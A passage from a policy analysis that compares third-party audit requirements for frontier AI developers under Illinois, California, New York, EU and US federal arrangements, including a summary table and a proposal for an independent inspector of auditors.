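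The code also requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing whether its risk management works and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that this requirement places no direct obligation on an outside assurance provider. A company could give the job to its own internal auditors, who may have excellent access but work for the company they are assessing. The European Commission can check a reassuring report without relying on the developer's auditor, either by evaluating the model itself or by appointing independent experts to do so.

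US federal arrangements for AI developers have so far been mainly voluntary. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following month, he complained that Congress had been unwilling to pass anything similar. The White House accord of September is also voluntary, and it promises outside review without giving clear instructions for it.

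A federal rule could replace some state requirements. Illinois will let companies comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rule if the state judges the two equivalent. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks a federal framework with its own audits might qualify. However, the Illinois Act's first condition is that the federal rule covers safety incident reporting, so it is unclear whether the clause would ever excuse a company from the Illinois audit.

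| Law or agreement | Must an audit happen? | May the auditor see logs? | What must the company publish? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | If "reasonably necessary"; logs not mentioned | A summary and the redacted report | No inspector in the audit provisions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apparently not | Unclear | Unclear | A state register with standards |
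| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | No audit for which to request them | A safety framework and reports on new models | No audit to check |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Outside evaluation for signatories, with exceptions | No express right to the developer's logs | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | The Commission can evaluate the model again |
| White House accord | Promised, but voluntary | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

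None of these arrangements clearly provides the kind of inspection that supports a financial audit opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose an AI version of the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They suggest that this body could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Several governments would appoint board members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to limit the influence of any one government or industry.

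Such an inspector would need the evidence to still exist. Illinois's audit provisions require a company to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but they don't require it to keep the logs the auditor read. Since the company can also forbid the auditor from keeping copies, an inspector who arrived two years later might find the signed report but not the logs it was based on.
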